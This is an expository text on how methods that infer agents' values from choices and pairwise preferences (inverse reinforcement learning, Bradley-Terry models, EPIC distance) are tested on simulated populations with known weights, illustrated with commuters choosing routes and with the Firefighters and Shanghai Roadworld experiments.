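# Testing methods that infer the values and behaviour of simulated populations

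## Simulated societies and the values given to them

Value inference is the attempt to work out what people or artificial agents care about, and how much, from what they do. A city planner might want to know how commuters trade speed against cost, and the designer of a software assistant might want to know the same about a single user. Social scientists have long used questionnaires to ask people about their values. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) object that the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and fail to match what people do in real life. They prefer to look for values in people's actions and in the reasons people give for them.

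Nobody can check values inferred from a real person's behaviour. A method may estimate that a commuter gives speed a weight of 0.7, but researchers cannot observe the true weight. They therefore usually begin with a simulated population, a society of artificial agents that each have their own rule or model of choice. The experimenter decides in advance what each agent values and how it chooses, and these settings are the ground truth. The method receives only the agents' choices, and the experimenter then compares its estimate with the ground truth.

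Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) replaced people with simulated humans in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for programs that learn from preferences, because researchers have no access to a real person's reward function and so cannot score a program against it. Simulated humans also answer at once and cost almost nothing. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) calls the use of simulated humans the standard approach and justifies it by the cost of human experiments.

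A known answer also helps to explain why a method failed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that bad performance with simulated answers can come from a learned reward that fits the data poorly or an agent that fails to maximise that reward. Human answers add two more possible causes, since people make mistakes and may want something other than a high score. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, learning worked with simulated answers and failed with human ones, which suggests that people's mistakes or different aims caused the failure.

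### Situations, actions and rewards

Most of this work describes the agents' world as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next situation when an agent takes a given action in the present one. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. The usual definition also includes a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score.

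*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the road map of Shanghai, with 714 road segments as the situations. An action is the choice of the next segment. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and the actions an agent takes in them, here a drive from origin to destination. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including those the agent has never reached.

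The reward function is a modelling device, not a payment to the simulated driver. The driver behaves as though it were trying to maximise its total reward over the whole trip.

### From a value to a value system

A single reward function ranks trips without separating the considerations behind the ranking. Researchers bring in values by splitting it into one score per value. In the Shanghai example, the efficiency score is the negative of travel time, and the sustainability score is the negative of fuel consumption. Such a set of scores, called a grounding, defines what each value means in a given domain. A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores on that value.

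A value system is the relative importance an agent gives to each value, usually written as weights that sum to 1. The standard way to combine the two is linear:

agent's score for a trajectory = (weight on value 1 × trajectory's score on value 1) + (weight on value 2 × trajectory's score on value 2) + …

Five commuters will serve as an example throughout. They care about speed and thrift, and each has three routes to work. Route A is fast and expensive and scores (10, 0), with speed first and thrift second. Route B scores (6, 6). Route C is slow and cheap and scores (0, 10). For simplicity each route counts as one decision, made at the front door. A commuter who puts 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on thrift gives route A a score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Route B gets 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6, and route C gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. This commuter takes A. The same sum for all five gives:

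| Weight on speed | Weight on thrift | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 6 | 4.5 | B |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 6 | 5.5 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | C |

The commuter at 0.55 cares more about speed than thrift but still rejects the fastest route, A, because B scores four points lower on speed and six points higher on thrift. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but prefers the slower of two routes. They warn that weights need careful reading because they depend on the units of the scores. A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with its grounding. If the experimenter had scored thrift in the table from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the commuter at 0.9 would score A at 9,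 B at 11.4 and C at 10, and would switch from A to B with no change in the weights.

The linear formula restricts what agents can be like. It lets a large gain on a minor value make up for a small loss on a major one. A person who would never give up any speed to save money fits only as an extreme case, with nearly all the weight on speed. Some researchers therefore model values as a strict ranking. The formula also can't represent an agent who wants less of some value, because its weights are positive. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede both limits but keep the formula, partly because it lets them judge a whole trip by summing over its steps.

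### The value system of a society

People can differ in the weight they give safety and in its grounding, meaning which options they consider safe. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with four friends who choose between a private car and car sharing, rating both from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. One friend thinks he drives badly, so he rates sharing as safer. Another gives the private car 7 on every value and sharing 1, while a third gives the reverse ratings. These last two will always choose differently, whatever weights they give the values, because their groundings are opposite on every value.

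Most tests on simulated societies set this kind of disagreement aside. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines a society's value system as a shared grounding, a set of value systems built on it, and an assignment of every agent to one of them. Agents assigned to the same value system form a group, or "cluster", and there can be anywhere from one group to as many as there are agents. The argument for a shared grounding is that people in one society, or one profession such as medicine, often agree well enough on what a value means while differing on its importance. That seems reasonable for travel time but is harder to accept for fairness, which some people take to mean equal shares of work and others a balance of give and take.

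For the commuters, the table of route scores is the shared grounding. One possible description of their society has three value systems, with weights on speed of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It assigns the two commuters who take route A to the first, the two who take route B to the second, and the last commuter to the third. Each group's weights then lead to the route its members choose. A single value system with the average weight on speed, 0.56, does worse because it leads to route B, which three of the five commuters do not take.

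Liscio and colleagues divide value inference into three steps. Value identification finds which values matter in a context. Value system estimation works out how each person ranks or weighs those values. Value system aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the society, although Liscio and colleagues add that people may cluster around several consensuses and that a single one might represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues address this by looking for several group agreements instead of one.

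Tests on simulated populations mostly concern estimation, because the experimenter has already named the values and the identification step is unnecessary. But as Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the three steps leave out learning the grounding itself, which is important here. Their method learns the grounding, the weights and the groups together, so it covers estimation and a form of aggregation. An error in the grounding can then pass into the weights, just as a wrong table of route scores would distort an estimate of the commuters' weights.

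### Two sources of evidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works from observed behaviour, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines its task as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations, which are example trajectories. When the grounding is already known, only the weights remain to be found. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues guess an agent's weights and compute the policy that a reward-maximising agent with those weights would follow. They count how often that policy would lead to each action in each situation, compare the counts with the agent's own, adjust the weights to shrink the gap, and repeat. For a commuter who takes route A, an initial speed weight of 0.5 predicts route B, so the weight has to rise. More than one set of weights may match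 the agent's behaviour.

The approach has known weaknesses when the subjects are people. Liscio and colleagues note that it assumes people are aware of their own reward functions, and that critics doubt whether anyone can estimate a person's values and degree of rationality at the same time. Observed choices also reveal little about the options an agent passes over. If a commuter takes route A every morning, a method that does not yet know the route scores cannot tell from this whether B is better than C.

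Preference-based learning gathers evidence about those neglected options by asking about them. In a pairwise comparison, an agent states which of two options or trajectories it prefers, or that it is indifferent. Researchers commonly code the answer as 1 for the first option, 0 for the second and 0.5 for indifference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The viewers picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. One advantage of this method is that people can often recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.

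To get from such answers to scores, a method needs an assumption about how scores produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability of preferring X to Y = exp(β × score of X) / [exp(β × score of X) + exp(β × score of Y)]

Here exp is the exponential function, and β is a number that Lee and colleagues call the rationality constant. Many papers leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. With β at 1, the commuter at 0.55, who scores B at 6 and A at 5.5, prefers B about 62% of the time. The commuter at 0.9, who scores A at 9 and B at 6, prefers A about 95% of the time. At β = 0, both answers are equally likely, whatever the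 scores. As β grows, the answers approach perfect consistency. The table of commuters shows that limit, where each commuter always takes the best route.

Fitting the model means adjusting the unknown scores or weights until the formula gives a high probability to the agents' answers. Answers to "Which route is faster?" give evidence about the grounding, whereas answers to "Which route do you prefer?" give evidence about the weights as well. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues ask each simulated agent both kinds of question about the same pair of trajectories, one for each value and one for the agent's overall preference. The study with the Shanghai map uses comparisons to infer the grounding and observed behaviour to infer the weights.

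### Three kinds of simulated population

Reward-maximising agents follow most directly from these definitions. The experimenter defines a grounding, gives each agent its weights, and computes a policy for those weights using reinforcement learning or a similar method. The agents then produce trajectories and answer comparisons using the same scores. The experimenter can check results against every part of the ground truth, including the policy. But these agents usually choose in just the way the method assumes people choose, so the test is easier than one with real people would be.

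Rule-based agents are used in agent-based models, which simulate many agents following simple rules so that researchers can study their collective behaviour. A rule-based commuter might keep to yesterday's route unless a neighbour arrived ten minutes sooner. The experimenter knows this rule exactly and can rerun it under new conditions, so the ground truth about behaviour is complete. The ground truth about values may be missing, because the rule assigns no weights to values, and someone has to interpret what a ten-minute threshold implies about speed and thrift. Agents also respond to one another, so a method that studies each commuter alone could mistake copying a neighbour for valuing speed. The procedure of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues uses a similar kind of interaction rule, in which agents keep a link to a neighbour only while the emerging agreement stays within limits they will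 tolerate. Its purpose is to reach agreements, not to test inference.

In the newest simulated populations, language models play the agents. The experimenter describes a person in a prompt, and the model produces that person's choices or opinions. *ExpertIVS* (2026) uses 14 model-based "sociological experts" to turn an individual's questionnaire answers into a structured profile. It also notes that many existing simulations include no explicit model of the individual's values, and that the results are sensitive to the wording of prompts. In such cases the ground truth is a description in words, and the model's behaviour may not follow from it. Some designs specify values as numbers. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), for example, gives each agent in a simulated environment numerical weights on seven value dimensions. People who had not seen the weights watched the agents and tried to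 infer the order of their values, and the researchers scored those guesses against the weights.

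## What counts as recovering a value system

An experimenter who has set the agents' weights still has to decide how close an inference must come before it counts as a success. A method can predict every choice an agent makes and still get its weights wrong. Researchers who report that they have recovered an agent's values may mean any of four things, and each generally demands more than the one before:

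1. **Same best choices.** The inferred values lead to the choices the agent actually makes in the situations studied.
2. **Same ranking.** They put all the available options in the agent's order, including the options it never takes.
3. **Same choices in new situations.** They still lead to the right choice after the options or the surroundings change.
4. **Same weights.** They match the numbers the experimenter set.

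A method can predict the right route for a commuter and still infer the wrong weight. Of the five commuters, those who put 0.55 and 0.45 on speed both take route B, so a method that inferred 0.45 for the commuter at 0.55 would predict the right route every morning. But this commuter scores A at 5.5 and C at 4.5, and a weight of 0.45 reverses those scores. If the city closed route B, the commuter would switch to A, but the method would predict C.

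The commuters at 0.9 and 0.7 both rank A above B and B above C, so they would make the same choice as each other whichever route closed. They could choose differently if the city opened route D, which scores (9, 4) and is nearly as fast as A but cheaper. The commuter at 0.9 scores D at 8.5 and A at 9, and so stays with A. The commuter at 0.7 scores D at 7.5 and A at 7, and so switches to D. A ranking of the existing routes is therefore enough to predict commuters' choices when a route closes, but not when a new one opens.

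With only the first three routes, every speed weight above 0.6 gives the ranking A, B, C, so a method that learns this full ranking can narrow a commuter's weight only to between 0.6 and 1. Route D divides that range at 0.8, and routes with other trade-offs would divide it further. A choice between one more point of speed and 2.4 more points of thrift, for instance, separates a weight of 0.70 from one of 0.71. If the new situations covered every conceivable trade-off, predicting all the choices correctly would require the exact weights. Real tests cover a few new situations, and some of those are easy to predict. For example, when D opens, the commuters at 0.55 and 0.45 both take it, although they rank A and C differently.

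The appropriate standard depends on the use. To predict traffic on today's roads, a method only needs to identify the agents' best choices correctly, but predicting the effect of a new road requires more. Even exact weights may give wrong predictions for a new road if an agent's weights change with the situation. For example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention, in the article that uses the Shanghai road map, a driver who generally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

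Their own formal standard requires only that a learned value system rank the options in the same order as the true one. They define a value system as an agent's ranking of the options and treat the weights as one way to represent it. Two representations are equivalent over a set of options if they rank that set identically. By this definition, the commuters at 0.9 and 0.7 have the same value system until route D opens.

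### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because the data do not single out one answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues credit this point to Ng and Russell, who showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

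One response is to add a rule that picks a single reward function from those that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Ng and Russell's original rule, which was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the largest margin. For a commuter who takes route A, the margin of A over B is 10 times the speed weight, minus 6, which is largest at a weight of 1. The rule would therefore wrongly infer a weight of 1 for both the commuter at 0.9 and the commuter at 0.7.

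Multiplying every reward in a reward function by the same positive number (a change of scale) or adding the same number to the score of every option (a shift) never affects which behaviour is best.

Shifting the score of every step by the same amount can change which trajectory an agent prefers, unless all the trajectories have the same number of steps or go on for ever. Suppose a drive over three road segments scores −6 in total and a drive over five segments scores −7. Adding 1 to the score of each segment changes the totals to −3 and −2, so the driver now prefers the longer drive.

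Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation, and changes the reward for each step as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. For a short trip it can be set to 1. Suppose a commuter can cross the river by a bridge, with step scores of −2 and −4, or by a tunnel, with −3 and −4. The totals are −6 and −7, so the commuter takes the bridge. Now give the bridge a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. The step onto the bridge scores 3 and the step off it scores −9, but the total is still −6, because the potential added on reaching a place is subtracted on leaving it.

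Anyone who read the new rewards as values would wrongly conclude that this commuter loves arriving at bridges and hates leaving them. The risk is greatest for methods that learn a separate reward for every step. A method that is given the grounding and fits only the weights is much less prone to this error, because its reward must be a weighted sum of the known scores.

### Which data remove which ambiguity

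Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of data can reveal. They assume unlimited data and a method that knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into choices. They then ask which different reward functions would still produce identical data. Their main results are:

| Data, in unlimited quantity | What the data leave open |
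|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Everything except which actions are best |
| How often an agent takes each action, if its mistakes follow a known exponential formula | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | The scale at least, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the step rewards |
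| Comparisons of whole trajectories with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Comparisons of pieces of trajectories with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its values than one that makes none. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are more common when the scores are close, so their frequency shows how large the difference is. With β at 1, the commuter at 0.7 chooses A over B about 73% of the time, and the commuter at 0.9 does so 95% of the time. Repeated answers about these two routes therefore distinguish the two commuters, which error-free rankings of A, B and C could not do. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the errors and on asking about each pair many times. It also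 depends on knowing β, since a commuter at 0.7 with a β of 3 would also choose A over B 95% of the time.

Questions about gambles can also measure differences without relying on mistakes. For the commuter at 0.9, route B is worth as much as a gamble with a 62.5% chance of A and a 37.5% chance of C. For the commuter at 0.7, the chance of A has to be 75%. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of such preferences determines the total scores of trajectories up to a shift and a change of scale.

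The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Most of these sources provide enough information to compute the best policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons do not when outcomes are uncertain, because choosing between risky actions requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

Predicting behaviour in new environments is harder, because reward functions that fit past behaviour equally well can predict different choices there. Suppose the riverside road is clear on half of all mornings and jammed on the other half. One reward function gives a clear drive 4 and a jam 0, and another gives both 2. The average is 2 either way, so a commuter with a safe alternative worth 3 avoids the road under both. If the city then removes the jams, the road is worth 4 under the first function and the commuter switches to it, but it is still worth 2 under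 the second. The commuter's earlier choices couldn't have shown which function was right, however many were observed. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a method can't determine how reward is divided among an action's outcomes, the reward it learns may be almost arbitrary wherever the outcome probabilities have changed. This problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, as it does on the Shanghai map.

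Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed and extended these limits. For agents whose mistakes follow the exponential formula, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the ambiguity by showing that behaviour depends only on differences between the actions' long-run scores, so raising the scores of all actions in a situation by the same amount does not change behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that no data, however rich, can rule out potential shaping, but that rewards which depend on the situation alone can be recovered up to a constant if the environment's transition probabilities satisfy a certain condition. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result from finite lists of situations and actions to much more general spaces.

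Researchers have several ways to choose among reward functions that fit the same policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all such functions and assumes that the true one has a simple structure. *Efficient Inference* adds a normalisation, a condition that only one of the equivalent functions satisfies. This makes the answer unique by convention, but the chosen function need not be the true one.

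Observing the agent in several environments provides new information. Skalse and colleagues expect this to help more than adding another type of data from the same environment, because most types leave similar ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee correct behaviour in a new one even if the reward remains partly unknown. For games, where each player responds to the others, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses rather than the exact reward. That seems sensible for predicting how a society of agents will behave, though it does not reveal their weights.

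### Fixing the scale of the grounding

So far the commuters' route scores have been known. When a method must also learn the grounding, the weights are meaningful only if something fixes the scale of each value. An agent with weights (1/2, 1/2) gives an option with speed score s and thrift score t a total of (s + t)/2. If all the speed scores are doubled and the weights changed to (1/3, 2/3), the total becomes (1/3) × 2s + (2/3) × t, or 2(s + t)/3, which ranks every option in the same order. No choice or comparison of preferences could show whether the agent cares equally about the two values or twice as much about thrift.

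Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deal with this by defining equivalent groundings. Two groundings are equivalent over a set of trajectories if they rank all the trajectories identically under every allowed set of weights. The definition is demanding because both groundings must use the same weights. Doubling the speed scores doesn't change the order of the routes by speed alone or by thrift alone. But a commuter who weights speed and thrift equally scores A, B and C at 5, 6 and 5 under the original grounding, and at 10, 9 and 5 after the doubling. The best route changes from B to A, so the groundings are not equivalent.

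The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore needs data on how much better one trajectory serves a value than another, not just which is better. For each value, they give it pairs of trajectories, each pair with a number y between 0 and 1, which they calculate by putting the true scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. They treat y as an exact measure of the difference between the scores, not as the probability of a particular answer. Routes A and B, with speed scores of 10 and 6, would get a y of about 0.982. The logarithm of y/(1 − y) equals the difference between the scores, so a method can work back from 0.982 to a difference of 4.

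Three propositions connect these comparisons to equivalence:

- **Proposition 1** says that the learned score of every trajectory in the data differs from its true score by the same constant. It assumes that the learning procedure reaches the best possible fit, that the model is able to represent the true scores, and that a chain of comparisons links every trajectory to every other. Without the chain, two separate sets of trajectories could each have their own constant, and comparisons between the sets would be unreliable.
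- **Proposition 2** says that a learned grounding is equivalent to the true one if the two differ only by a constant for each value and a single positive scale factor common to all values. The constants may vary from value to value, but the scale factor may not, for the reason the doubled speed scores show.
- **Proposition 3** extends the guarantee to trajectories outside the data. If the true and learned rewards are both weighted sums of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories recover the reward exactly. "Well-chosen" means that the trajectories' feature totals, with a 1 appended to each, are linearly independent. With three features, four trajectories would do.

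The framework assumes a linear formula, and it also assumes that considerations other than values matter only to break ties. The second assumption is a strong one for people, who also have needs, habits and goals. The exact y is another idealisation, because it requires someone to report precise differences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate trajectories on a numerical scale instead, which would give approximate values of y.

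### Firefighters: the weights come back

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on single agents in two simulated environments.

In the Firefighters environment, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building. It can take 5 actions, such as evacuating occupants, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The 400 possible situations combine the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants, the state of the equipment, the agent's knowledge of the building and the agent's health. The two values are professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible). They can conflict. For example, stopping to learn about an unfamiliar building earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity.

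The method learned the grounding from 10,000 comparisons drawn from a pool of 9,000 trajectories. The true scores follow rules that depend on the circumstances, and the learned scores were close but imperfect. To test whether the errors mattered, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the same weights to the true and learned groundings and compared how they ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. The rankings agreed on 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs, depending on the weights.

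They then created six agents that gave professionalism weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With the true grounding, the method recovered all the weights to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, no weight was off by more than 0.002, and the inferred value systems ranked at least 99.2% of random pairs correctly.

This meets every standard the experiment tested, but the conditions were very favourable. The method infers weights by matching the agent's action counts, or visit counts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the true counts directly from the agent's policy, whereas anyone studying a real agent would have to estimate them from a sample of trajectories. This matters because the agents behave rather alike. Over 50 actions, an agent that gives professionalism no weight collects an average of about 4.26 points of it, and an agent that gives weight to nothing else collects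 about 4.89. Exact counts show such small differences without sampling error.

The agents also chose their actions at random, with probabilities that rose exponentially with expected reward, and the method predicted their actions using the same rule. This is close to the case in which Skalse and colleagues prove that the sizes of differences in reward can be inferred from action frequencies. The result is good evidence that the weights are identifiable under a correct model of choice, but little evidence about how many trajectories a method would need.

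### Roadworld: the routes match and the weights do not

In Roadworld, the environment built on the Shanghai map, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Each road segment adds fuel use, discomfort and time, each equal to a fixed rate for the type of road multiplied by the segment's length. Unlike the firefighters, the drivers always take the route that best fits their weights.

Learning the grounding was easy. The method received the three costs as inputs, so it had only to find out which cost belonged to which value. After 7,000 comparisons its rankings agreed with the true ones on all the test pairs. The inferred weights then led to exactly the same visit counts as the true weights in every repetition, which means the same routes from every origin, apart from ties. Yet many of the weights were wrong. In this table, each set of weights gives sustainability first, comfort second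 and efficiency third, and the last column shows the share of random pairs of trajectories ranked correctly:

| True weights | Inferred weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.286, 0.667, 0.047) | 99.6% |
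| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |
| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | (0.615, 0.007, 0.377) | 98.6% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The largest errors are in the second row. The driver puts no weight on sustainability, but the method inferred 0.148. It also inferred a weight of 0.447 on efficiency instead of 0.67, an error of 0.223. The weight on comfort is never off by more than 0.075 in any row.

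Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Per unit of length, a primary road has a penalty of 12 for fuel and 14.29 for time, and a residential street has penalties of 20 and 66.67. A driver who avoids residential streets could be trying to save either fuel or time. Discomfort runs the other way, at 30 for the primary road and 1 for the residential street, so a driver's routes give more information about the weight on comfort. The true drivers' behaviour supports this explanation. The driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), who gives no weight to sustainability, and the driver who weights all three values equally take routes whose average scores differ by no more than 0.002 on any value.

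Correlation may not be the whole explanation. The Roadworld drivers never make mistakes, so their behaviour shows only which routes are best, just as a commuter who takes route A could have any speed weight above 0.6. The firefighters' choices were random and their values less correlated, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much each difference contributed. Rerunning Roadworld with drivers who sometimes take the second-best route would help to separate the two effects.

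The wrong weights would matter if the roads changed in a way that broke the correlation. Suppose a new route saves the driver in the second row one unit of fuel cost, adds 0.2 units of time cost and is equally comfortable. Switching would lose the driver 0.134 points under the true weights, so the driver stays on the old route. The inferred weights wrongly predict a switch because they score it as a gain of about 0.059 points. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the inferred weights only on the original road network, where those weights predict every route correctly.

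## Measuring whether values were recovered

For a single agent, the main measures are the error in the weights, agreement on pairwise comparisons, and a distance between the true and inferred reward functions. In Roadworld, the weights inferred for one driver produced all the right routes and ranked 95% of random pairs of trajectories correctly, but the weight on efficiency was off by 0.223. A researcher could report any of these figures as the result.

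These measures can disagree about which estimate is best. The table applies them to three commuters. The last, at 0.61, is new. The distance is EPIC, explained below, which runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones.

| True weight on speed | Inferred weight | Weight error | Pairs ranked correctly (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Distance between reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 0.07 |
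| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 0.65 |
| 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 2 of 3 | 0.04 |

The first estimate gets every comparison right despite having the largest weight error. The last estimate has the smallest weight error but predicts route B instead of the correct route, A, though the commuter would lose only 0.1 points by that mistake.

### Error in the weights

Weight error is the difference between the true weights and the inferred ones. With more than two values, researchers have to say how they combine the differences. For the Roadworld driver, the three differences are 0.148, 0.075 and 0.223, so the error is 0.446 using the sum and 0.223 using the maximum.

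This measure tests whether a method recovered the same weights, the strictest of the four standards, and it requires the ground truth. It doesn't account for whether an error changes any choice. The size of an error also depends on the units of the grounding, because the weights do. If the experimenter scores thrift from 0 to 100 and adjusts the weights to keep every commuter's preferences the same, the speed weight of 0.9 becomes about 0.989 and the speed weight of 0.7 becomes about 0.959, so the gap between the two commuters shrinks from 0.2 to 0.03. Weight errors are therefore comparable only between methods that use the same grounding, and they are hard to interpret when a method has learned its own.

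### Agreement on held-out comparisons

Pairwise agreement is the share of comparisons in which the answer implied by the inferred values matches the agent's. Researchers hold some comparisons back from training, because a flexible model can reproduce its training answers without having learned anything general. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their 2026 study of simulated societies, train on half of each agent's comparisons and test on the other half.

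The measure works for any kind of model and doesn't require the true weights, so researchers can also use it with real people. Its main weakness is that it ignores the size of a mistake. Reversing two routes that score 6.1 and 6 counts as much as reversing two that score 9 and 1. Ties cause a smaller problem. In the 2025 study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, an answer of "indifferent" counts as matched only if the inferred scores are exactly equal, which almost never happens when a neural network produces them.

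The choice of test pairs can inflate agreement. For the commuter at 0.55, an inferred weight of 0.45 ranks two of the three pairs correctly, or 67%. Suppose the test also includes two much worse routes, E with scores of (0.5, 0.5) and F with scores of (0, 0). The five routes make ten pairs. Both weights rank A, B and C above E, and E above F, so the estimate ranks all seven new pairs correctly. Agreement rises to 90%, even though the estimate still ranks A and C in the wrong order.

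Random trajectories can have the same effect, since many of them are bad by any standard. In the 2026 study, 80% of the simulated trajectories come from agents that mostly follow their best policy, and the rest come from a random policy. Comparing a trajectory from one of these agents with a random one is often easy, whatever the weights. A more demanding test would report agreement separately for pairs in which each option is better on at least one value, since only in those pairs does the preferred option depend on the weights.

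*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes another problem, which holding comparisons back does not solve. A test set shows only that the inferred reward is accurate for the kind of trajectories in the set, and a policy that maximises that reward may lead to trajectories unlike any of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) had the same concern, so their method keeps querying the agents about new trajectories generated by the policies it is learning.

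### EPIC: a distance that ignores shaping

Some methods learn a separate reward for every step, so there are no weights to compare. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work either. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a large number creates a huge numerical difference without changing any preference. A reward function with tiny values is also numerically very close to its own negative, even though the negative reverses every preference.

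The usual alternative was to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earned. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead, because a policy can still choose the best option when the inferred reward ranks the others wrongly.

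Their own proposal, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly. The first stage removes potential shaping. For a step from situation s to situation s′, it computes:

adjusted reward = reward for the step + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward over all steps)

The averages are over random actions and random next situations, whether or not an agent could get there in one step.

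The bridge from the previous section shows why this works. Suppose there are just three places, home, bridge and work, all equally likely in the averages, and γ is 1. Giving the bridge a potential of 5 has these effects on the step from home to the bridge:

- The reward for the step itself rises by 5.
- The average reward for leaving the bridge falls by 3.33. Each departure loses 5, but a random destination regains 5 one time in three.
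- The average reward for leaving home rises by 1.67, because one destination in three is the bridge.
- The average over all steps stays the same.

The adjusted reward changes by 5 − 3.33 − 1.67 = 0, so the commuter who seemed to value arriving at bridges has the same adjusted reward as before.

The second stage draws a sample of steps and computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards. The distance is then:

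EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so EPIC ignores them as well.

Each commuter route is a single step from home to work, so the first stage adds the same number to all three of a commuter's scores and does not change the correlation. The commuter with a weight of 0.55 scores the routes at 5.5, 6 and 4.5, while an inferred weight of 0.45 gives scores of 4.5, 6 and 5.5. The correlation between these is only 1/7, which gives the distance of 0.65 in the table. For weights of 0.9 and 0.7, the correlation is 0.99 and the distance is 0.07. A gap of 0.1 near the middle of the scale produces a much larger distance than a gap of 0.2 near the end, because commuters in the middle are close to indifferent between A and C.

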